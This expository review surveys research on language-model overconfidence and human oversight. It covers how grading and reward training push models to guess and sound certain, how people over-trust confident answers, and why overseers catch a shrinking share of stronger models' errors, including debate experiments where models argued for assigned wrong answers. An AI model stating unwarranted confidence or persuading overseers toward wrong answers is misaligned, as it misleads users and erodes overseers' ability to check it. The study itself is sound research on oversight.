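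Pretraining does not make models overconfident, however. The probabilities a pretrained model assigns to possible answers tend to match how often those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and less well calibrated afterwards. Overconfidence therefore seems to come mostly from the later stages of training, which could instead have taught the model to admit ignorance.

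Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that guessing therefore gives a model a chance of scoring that it wouldn't have if it left the answer blank. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other sometimes gave partial credit.

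Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and about 72 if it guesses. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one that guesses, even though it gives about 28 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

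p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 paper prints the figure as two, but its formula gives three, and so does the 2026 version.) In the example, guessing would now gain 12 points and lose 84, so the total would fall from 60 to −12. A model would score highest by abstaining on all 40 questions.

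The arithmetic is correct, but it explains only part of the problem. Test scores affect models only if developers consider them when choosing data, training methods and final versions. That is very plausible for companies that advertise the scores, but the arithmetic can't prove it. The popular tests also can't explain why models of similar accuracy differ so much in how often they guess, since every company faces the same tests. Companies must also differ in how much accuracy they will give up to avoid mistakes.

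In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how models respond when told the penalty for a wrong answer. They put the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was the equivalent of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At the three-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

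Kalai and colleagues then had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the instructions included nothing about scoring, this reduced mistakes but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions included the penalty for a mistake, the method improved the score at every penalty tested.

### How rewards change stated confidence

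After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight models before and after this stage. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of calibration error. These figures use the probabilities the models assigned to each option, but calibration also worsened when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

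Preference training is one explanation. Developers usually train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. The same paper cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to give higher scores to confidently worded answers, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

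The study includes a larger and a smaller model from each of three families, and after training the larger one was always better calibrated. Google's Gemma 3, for example, had a calibration error of 42 points with 4 billion parameters and 25 points with 27 billion. The larger models were also more accurate, which tends to lower calibration error by itself, so we can't tell how much better they were at judging their own answers.

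Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a program can check, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake is penalized no more than "I don't know". *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another side effect. After a long chain of reasoning, the probability a model assigns to its final answer mostly reflects whether that answer fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

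Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counted. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score for that answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses 0.01.

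Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible for that answer. In general, a model that states the true chance p has an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get the maximum by giving an answer with no chance of being right and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the reward for doing so is zero.

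Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
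|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, trained task | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, trained task | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, other tasks | 54% | 50% | 68% |

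With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time and overconfident by about 37 points, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%, for wrong answers as well as right ones. With RLCR, its average confidence was at most about 65%. Its confidence when wrong was probably no higher than that, because the table makes it unlikely that the model was surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

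This is better evidence about causes than a comparison between companies' products, because both versions began as the same model and trained on the same questions. They ended up almost equally accurate, but the difference in reward produced a gap of about 35 points in their confidence when wrong.

The results with the ordinary reward also show how the argument about capable models can hold. Accuracy on the trained task rose by 23 points and calibration error fell by 16, but the model's confidence in its mistakes rose, or at least did not fall. Someone who checked only accuracy and calibration error would have missed this.

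With RLCR, calibration error was still 21 points on unfamiliar tasks, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that contradicted one another. The experiment also used a small model, and the published results do not show whether the companies behind the leading models use anything similar. Still, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* describes direct training of confidence as the leading approach among researchers. It proposes also comparing the model's stated confidence in each answer with its confidence in its answers to other questions, because a user who accepts only the surest answers makes the same comparison.

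### What a model's self-assessment depends on

Models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own than when it appears to be a user's. In the study of instruction training, the difference on multiple-choice questions averaged between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was between 8 and 22 points. This may be surprising, because models often flatter users by agreeing with them.

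The researchers asked about all four options for each question. Only one could be right, so the confidence levels should have added up to 100%. They added up to 198–315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting a model's answer as somebody else's reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes training ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without written reasoning. Before training, the correlation between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, the researchers read confidence from an extra output they had added to the models, and the correlation was 0.73.

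On arithmetic questions very similar to those in training, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. On less familiar subjects, it more closely followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. Consistency and accuracy usually go together, but not when the model has learned something false. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 88% on the scale Yax and colleagues use.

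One of the models, trained and tested on different areas of medicine, was far too confident on many questions of this kind. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, even on questions it almost always got wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief and a true one can produce the same signal inside the model, in which case that signal would not distinguish them.

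Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the same kind of error in a small test with 100 trivia questions. Two models answered each question, then answered it three more times. Of the 17 wrong answers, the models repeated six all three times. Asking repeatedly would have flagged the other eleven as doubtful, but those six would have seemed reliable.

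This gives some support to the idea that stronger models' errors are more confident. As a model improves, it should make fewer errors from not knowing, where its answers tend to vary. Falsehoods it has learned firmly may take longer to disappear and would then make up a larger share of the remaining errors. This is a prediction from the results of Yax and colleagues, who tested no large models.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from United Nations climate reports and asked how confident the scientists had been in each one, from low to very high. With larger reasoning budgets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence more. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level 48.7% of the time by reasoning alone and 89.3% with web search.

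That experiment measures how well a model guesses other people's confidence, not how well it judges its own answers. The advantage of search may also be inflated, because the climate reports print the confidence level directly after each statement and a model with search could have found it there.

Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model was better calibrated when it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error was 3 points with the analysis and 9 without it. The same analysis did little for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, whose error fell only from 37 to 34. They also cite earlier studies that disagree, some finding that more reasoning makes models more overconfident or worse at abstaining, and others that it improves calibration. More reasoning may well raise a model's confidence if it builds a case for an answer, and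 may lower it if it looks for weaknesses, but a model seems to need the right training to make much use of either.

### Where the comparison with human experts holds

Weather forecasters, the standard example of good calibration, work in the conditions that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires, and they get daily feedback on the probabilities they state.

A model in right-or-wrong training gets prompt, clear feedback on thousands of problems, more than any forecaster could expect. It becomes more accurate but stays badly overconfident, probably because the feedback covers only its answers. A forecaster who said 90% and was wrong remembers saying 90% and may be more careful next time. Ordinary training has no such step unless the developer adds one. RLCR does this by also scoring the model's stated confidence, which makes the model better at stating it.

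The comparison between people and models holds quite well for incentives. Schools and employers often reward people for having an answer, and most tests do the same for models. The comparison also holds for errors that come from learning something false. The experts in Han and Dunning's study may have been taught some of their confident mistakes, and the models Yax and colleagues tested were overconfident on questions where they reliably chose the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's confidence in what they see also follows how consistent their judgments are more closely than how accurate they are.

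But Kalai and colleagues observe that people also learn the value of admitting doubt from life outside school, where a bluff can be embarrassing or harmful. By contrast, a model that misleads a user will remain just as confident unless its developer collects the mistake and trains the model on it.

Models have an advantage over people when someone trains their confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers learned to be more cautious in general but got no better at noticing which questions were hard. RLCR made the model less confident overall and also better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A developer can also train a model that millions of people use this way, whereas every expert has to learn it separately.

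Developers can change how confidently a model answers without changing its knowledge, so research on human experts is a poor guide to how confident the next model will be when it is wrong. The reward the developer uses in training is a better guide, but companies rarely publish it in enough detail for overseers to use.

The human evidence may be more useful for long tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that RLCR and similar methods train confidence in a single answer, and none trains an agent to predict whether it will eventually succeed at a task with many steps. An agent partway through a week of work is in a similar position to Tetlock's overconfident political experts, who seldom got clear feedback on their predictions.

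## How much people rely on a source's stated confidence

There is good evidence that people trust a confident answer more than a hesitant one. It is less clear whether they rely on confidence even more when the source has a good record, because people who know how often a source has been right may stop paying attention to how sure it sounds.

### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. An early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*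 (2001), adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

An adviser was right if the probability they gave fell on the correct side of 50%. Suppose the moderate adviser gave a stock a 70% chance of rising and the overconfident adviser gave it 95%. Both were right if the stock rose and wrong if it fell, though the overconfident adviser was further off when it fell. The two advisers made the same number of correct calls over all 24 stocks, but the students thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also credited that adviser with more correct calls. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right.

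Not everyone makes this assumption. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when there is little room for doubt. That makes sense, since a listener who knows that stocks are hard to predict has good reason to distrust someone who sounds certain about them. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser, so thoughtful overseers may still be swayed by overconfidence.

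Trusting confident people is often sensible. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) notes that in earlier experiments where advisers expressed the confidence they really felt, the confident ones were often more accurate. In some of those experiments, advisers also earned more when their listeners got the answer right, which gave them a reason to be honest about their doubts. Many professional advisers, however, earn money when clients buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is any good.

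Even an honest source can be confident for bad reasons. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigator might once have shown a witness a lineup made up entirely of suspects, then told the witness that a hesitant identification was clearly the right decision. This remark would make the witness more confident without adding any evidence, and by the trial the jury would see an honest person make a mistake with great confidence. Training on human preferences can similarly make a language model sound surer without teaching it anything.

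### When listeners learn of an error

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found a limit to the confidence heuristic. A mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes participants judging two witnesses to a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

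MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a particular person's confidence matches the facts, and then go by that evidence. People seem to learn to do this. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence was misplaced.

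Sah and colleagues tested how much people's reliance on a confident adviser depends on finding out whether the adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then heard an estimate from an adviser who, they were told, had seen a full-body picture. They could then revise their own guess. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, and others were wrong about all five. Independently of accuracy, some advisers stated an average confidence of 95% and others 30%.

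In the first study, all 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They rated the advisers' credibility on a five-point scale. Inaccurate advisers averaged 2.23 if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had been unconfident. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones averaged 4.00 and the unconfident ones 3.67.

The second study had 377 participants and varied whether they could learn how accurate the adviser was. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far they moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's. For example, someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 moved 75% of the way.

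| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback | 72% | 63% |
| No feedback | 93% | 60% |
| Feedback for sale | 77% | 54% |
| For sale, participant bought some | 67% | 68% |
| For sale, participant bought none | 83% | 42% |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, the difference was large, and whether the adviser was right had no effect. The last two rows are weaker evidence because participants chose for themselves whether to buy.

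When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of participants with an unconfident adviser bought some, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to seek feedback that could have shown it was misplaced.

People also penalized exposed overconfidence less than their credibility ratings suggest. In the first study, people who had just watched their adviser miss five times in a row still moved 54% of the way towards the adviser's next five estimates, whether or not the adviser had been confident. Perhaps they kept following because they thought the adviser had a better photograph. Many overseers similarly believe the model has read more than they have.

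### Errors that are rare or surface late

People who use an overconfident weak model soon see it make mistakes. If its stated confidence is 90% but it is right only 60% of the time, the chance that its first ten answers are all right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A stronger model might have a stated confidence of 99% and be right 95% of the time. Its error rate is five times what its stated confidence implies, but the chance of ten right answers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most people who tried it ten times would see no reason to doubt it.

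Undiscovered errors make this worse. If the overseer eventually learns of only one in five of the stronger model's errors, known errors will appear in 1% of its answers. That matches its stated confidence, so the model would look perfectly calibrated even over thousands of answers. The credit associate who passes on a wrong "yes" may hear about it from an auditor months later, or not at all. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that real feedback is usually "spotty, delayed, and biased".

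People find it hard to detect a source's overconfidence without such help. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people guess which of three cities a photograph came from, with suggestions from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 70% for one group, 80% for another and 60% for a third.

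Only 26% of the people who worked with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. People adopted this AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the well-calibrated version, and a measure of how often they followed wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%. The AI still improved their accuracy, but by 7 points instead of 12. Underconfidence reduced the benefit by about as much. The group that saw an average stated confidence of 60% took less of the advice and gained 6.5 points.

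In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people how well calibrated the AI was and whether each answer was right. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed less wrong advice. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their overall results were no better. Ideally, they would have read "80%" as "70%" and kept using the advice, but people seem to treat misplaced confidence as a reason to distrust the whole source.

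*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) cites earlier work finding that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and that an equal number of correct decisions does not fully restore that trust. An overseer may therefore trust a strong model too much for a long time, then too little after noticing an error.

### How users respond to a model's wording

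Language models usually express confidence in words, and the choice of words strongly affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure for the neutral phrase "I would answer it's" was 68%, higher than for "I'm pretty sure it's". All these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

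A model's usual wording can leave out its internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and three models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2. They measured each model's internal confidence and picked questions on which it varied widely. Participants saw only the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

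For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and each was either long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short, or just the statement of confidence. People trusted an answer more when the wording was surer. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and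 57% with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could be chance. A model that explains its mistakes at length will therefore seem more reliable than a terse one that states the same confidence.

When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging the model's answers. But their own answers did not improve. They knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that the model is unsure is useful mainly to people who can act on it, for example by opening the source documents.

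In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. Half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge for some participants, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with an impersonal one for others, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

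| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges raised participants' overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, roughly what people achieved without AI. The AI was right only half the time, so the result doesn't show whether a good model helps, but it does show how much a confident manner can mislead people when the answer is wrong. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

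Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Part of the hedges' benefit seems to have come from making people warier in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw any hedges. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. This comparison was exploratory and the estimates are imprecise.

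People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system than people who saw no hedges (2.91 versus 3.25 out of 5). Developers who want a popular product may therefore have a reason to leave hedges out, even though hedges help users avoid mistakes.

### Whether people take on the model's confidence

An overseer's own confidence also matters, because people who feel sure are less likely to check. Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to wrong AI advice made people nearly twice as confident, but this could simply mean they believed the advice.

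Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *As Confidence Aligns*. They had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80%, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

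During the middle block, participants recorded their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's average, so they must have picked up its general confidence level instead of copying it case by case. The change lasted after the AI was gone among people who got no feedback. It was smaller among people who learned after each prediction whether it was right, and what remained in the last block could have been chance.

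The effect was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations in the middle block. It includes movement in both directions, so someone whose confidence fell from 95% to 85% could count as having moved closer to the AI. But the participants became no more accurate, so the AI's confidence level was not appropriate for them. The AI was a simple statistical classifier, and a fluent chatbot could have a stronger or weaker effect.

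People can gain confidence from an AI and still rely on it too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation. Their confidence rose during the task, but the explanation did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but only about 50% of their own decisions were correct after they saw its answers. Unless the AI did much worse than usual on these cases, they must have rejected many of its correct answers.

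### The confidence of an answer and the record of its source

An overseer can rely on an answer because it comes with a stated confidence of 95%, or because the model has usually been right before. People who discuss the risks of capable models often fail to distinguish these reasons, although each calls for a different remedy. Better calibration would help an overseer who relies on stated confidence, but it would do little for one who accepts every answer from a model with a good record.

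A source's stated confidence affects which of its answers people accept. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants adopted an AI's predictions more often when it stated high confidence. This was true even of those who had to decide whether to rely on the AI before seeing its prediction. Showing a confidence between 50% and 80% made little difference compared with showing none, so the effect came mainly from confidence above 80%, the range where confident errors occur. The effect on trust ratings may be small. *Why not both?* (2023) reports that trust was 3.7% higher when the model was confident and 5% higher when participants were confident in their own predictions.

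Rechkemmer and Yin compared the effects of a model's confidence and its record of accuracy. Participants predicted, with the model's help, whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The researchers varied the model's level of confidence, the accuracy they reported for it and the accuracy participants saw for themselves.

Participants were more likely to believe a model's predictions were right when the model was more confident, but they were not reliably more likely to follow the predictions or say they trusted the model. Higher accuracy, of both kinds, did make them more likely to follow the predictions and to say they trusted the model. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement, the model's confidence accounts for 11% of the variation in belief, and its reported accuracy for 1.6%. Confidence accounts for 0.3% of the variation in how often people agreed with the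 model, and reported accuracy for 0.7%. Reported accuracy therefore affected behaviour more than confidence did, but both effects were small.

This does not contradict the finding that people accept confident answers more often. Rechkemmer and Yin gave different participants models with different levels of confidence, so no participant could compare a more confident model with a less confident one. People may well accept a model's answers more readily when its stated confidence is 95% than when it is 60%, yet follow a model no more when its confidence is always 95% than when it is always 60%.

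People also rely more on a good source as they gain experience with it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people's trust in a system grew with use if the system was at least 70% accurate and fell if it was not.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence persuades people more when the source has a good record, which would make a strong model's "95%" more persuasive than a weak model's. McKenzie and colleagues found that students expected experts' "90% sure" ranges to contain the truth far more often than novices' "90% sure" ranges. In the first study by Sah and colleagues, confidence raised the credibility of accurate advisers and lowered that of inaccurate ones.

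Participants' behaviour in that study points more towards replacement. Once they knew how accurate an adviser was, stated confidence had no clear effect on how far they followed the advice. They moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers on average, with no reliable difference between advisers who had stated about 95% confidence and those who had stated about 30%. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, similarly describes performance as the most important influence on trust in a model, and says that accurate statements of confidence help when performance drops.

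If overseers judge a strong model by its track record instead of its stated confidence, they may ignore doubts that are justified. Suppose a model gives 90 of 100 answers at 99% confidence and gets one wrong, and gives the other ten at 60% confidence and gets four wrong. An overseer who checked only those ten could catch four of the five errors, but an overseer who had learned that the model is right 95% of the time might accept all ten without checking. Ignoring low confidence did no harm in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, because the hesitant advisers with good records were right every time. The experiment did not test an adviser with a good record whose doubts were justified, which is the case that matters most for overseeing a well-calibrated model.

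## Whether overseers catch the errors of stronger models

The argument that stronger models' mistakes are more dangerous also depends on overseers being less able to catch them. The errors could be harder to see, or overseers could look less carefully because they rarely find one. The clearest test would be to give people wrong answers from a weak model and a strong one and count how many they catch from each. Few experiments do that, so most of the evidence comes from studies of a single model or of people doing other kinds of checking.

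### Researching a model's answers

Recchia and colleagues gave overseers much more time than most experiments do. They hired 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-answer questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, without chatbots, they gave a final estimate. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

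Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

Participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research meant to test them. Their written comments suggest this happened because many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant, for example, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias may have led participants to believe the model initially, and confirmation bias then kept their research from correcting that belief.

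Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure, and their search would never cast doubt on a right answer. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to 86% if the search would expose a wrong answer half the time, but only to 77% if it would do so one time in ten. These participants' searches were probably quite weak, since experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions about its wrong answers were likely to lead a nonexpert towards the right one.

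More hopefully, participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, raising the odds they gave it by about half as large a factor as when it was right.

Participants without the suggested questions scored about half a question lower than they would have by accepting every answer, so they must have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. Their rejections were still better than random. Three-quarters of the answers were right, so rejecting answers at random would have thrown out three right ones for every wrong one.

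In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues also describe ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers lowered the best participants' scores, though it may have moved people's scores closer to the model's own accuracy.

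The last 39 of the 106 participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers after their research.

The experiment shows that a diligent nonexpert with a search engine and 20 minutes may give very little protection against a model's errors. It used only one model, now several years old, so it cannot show that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch.

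### Knowing the answer instead of checking it

An earlier experiment seemed much more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with a model while answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The other came from QuALITY and asked about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

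| | Person alone | Model at its best | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Stories (QuALITY) | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, which suggests that oversight worked, but the figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group who had beaten the model without help, and they showed participants the right answer after every question, which real overseers seldom see.

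Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This can beat both the person and the model without anyone ever detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning. The gain comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong:

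team accuracy − model accuracy = K × (1 − m)

K is the share of questions the person knows, and m is the model's accuracy on those questions.

Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. A model gets 30 of those 40 right and 35 of the other 60, for a score of 65. The overseer corrects the 10 mistakes on the questions they know, raising the score to 75. A stronger model gets 39 of the 40 right and 50 of the other 60, for a score of 89. The overseer can correct only one mistake, raising the score to 90. The overseer caught 10 of the first model's 35 errors but only 1 of the stronger model's 11, despite being just as knowledgeable and careful.

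If a model learns what its overseer knows, the overseer will probably catch a smaller share of its errors, even without deception or laziness. This is one of the best reasons to expect that share to fall as models improve.

The evidence that Bowman's participants worked this way is less conclusive. On the exam questions, they did best when they did not consult the model. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. But people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. The explanation also fails for the stories, because participants had no time to read them in full and could not already know the answers. Instead, they checked the model's answers by asking it for quotations and searching the text for them.

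In a smaller experiment of their own, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four difficult questions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. But participants' overall accuracy was 71%, which means they also got wrong about 100 questions that the model had initially answered correctly.

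Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors, because in 20 of them the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got contradictory statements from the model, worked out the right answer from its responses, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on falsehoods that a model has learned firmly.

Recchia and colleagues also describe research by Khan and colleagues that comes closer to the ideal test because it varied the strength of the model. The researchers assigned a model an answer to argue for, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, and their accuracy fell as a result. This suggests a stronger model can make a wrong answer harder to reject. But a model that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully than one assigned to argue for a wrong answer.

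More recent evidence shows that people may add little when teamed with a model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on 952 test questions about science, long documents, searchable facts and signs of deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9% right. The best method for choosing between the two answers got 69.3% right, an improvement over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

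People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, but these made up more than a quarter of the model's errors, so a perfect method for choosing between the two answers would have improved the results considerably. The researchers couldn't use the model's confidence to find those questions, because it was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers. On the tests of detecting deception, the model's confidence provided no useful information.

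Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The assistance helped people adopt correct answers much more than it helped them catch mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

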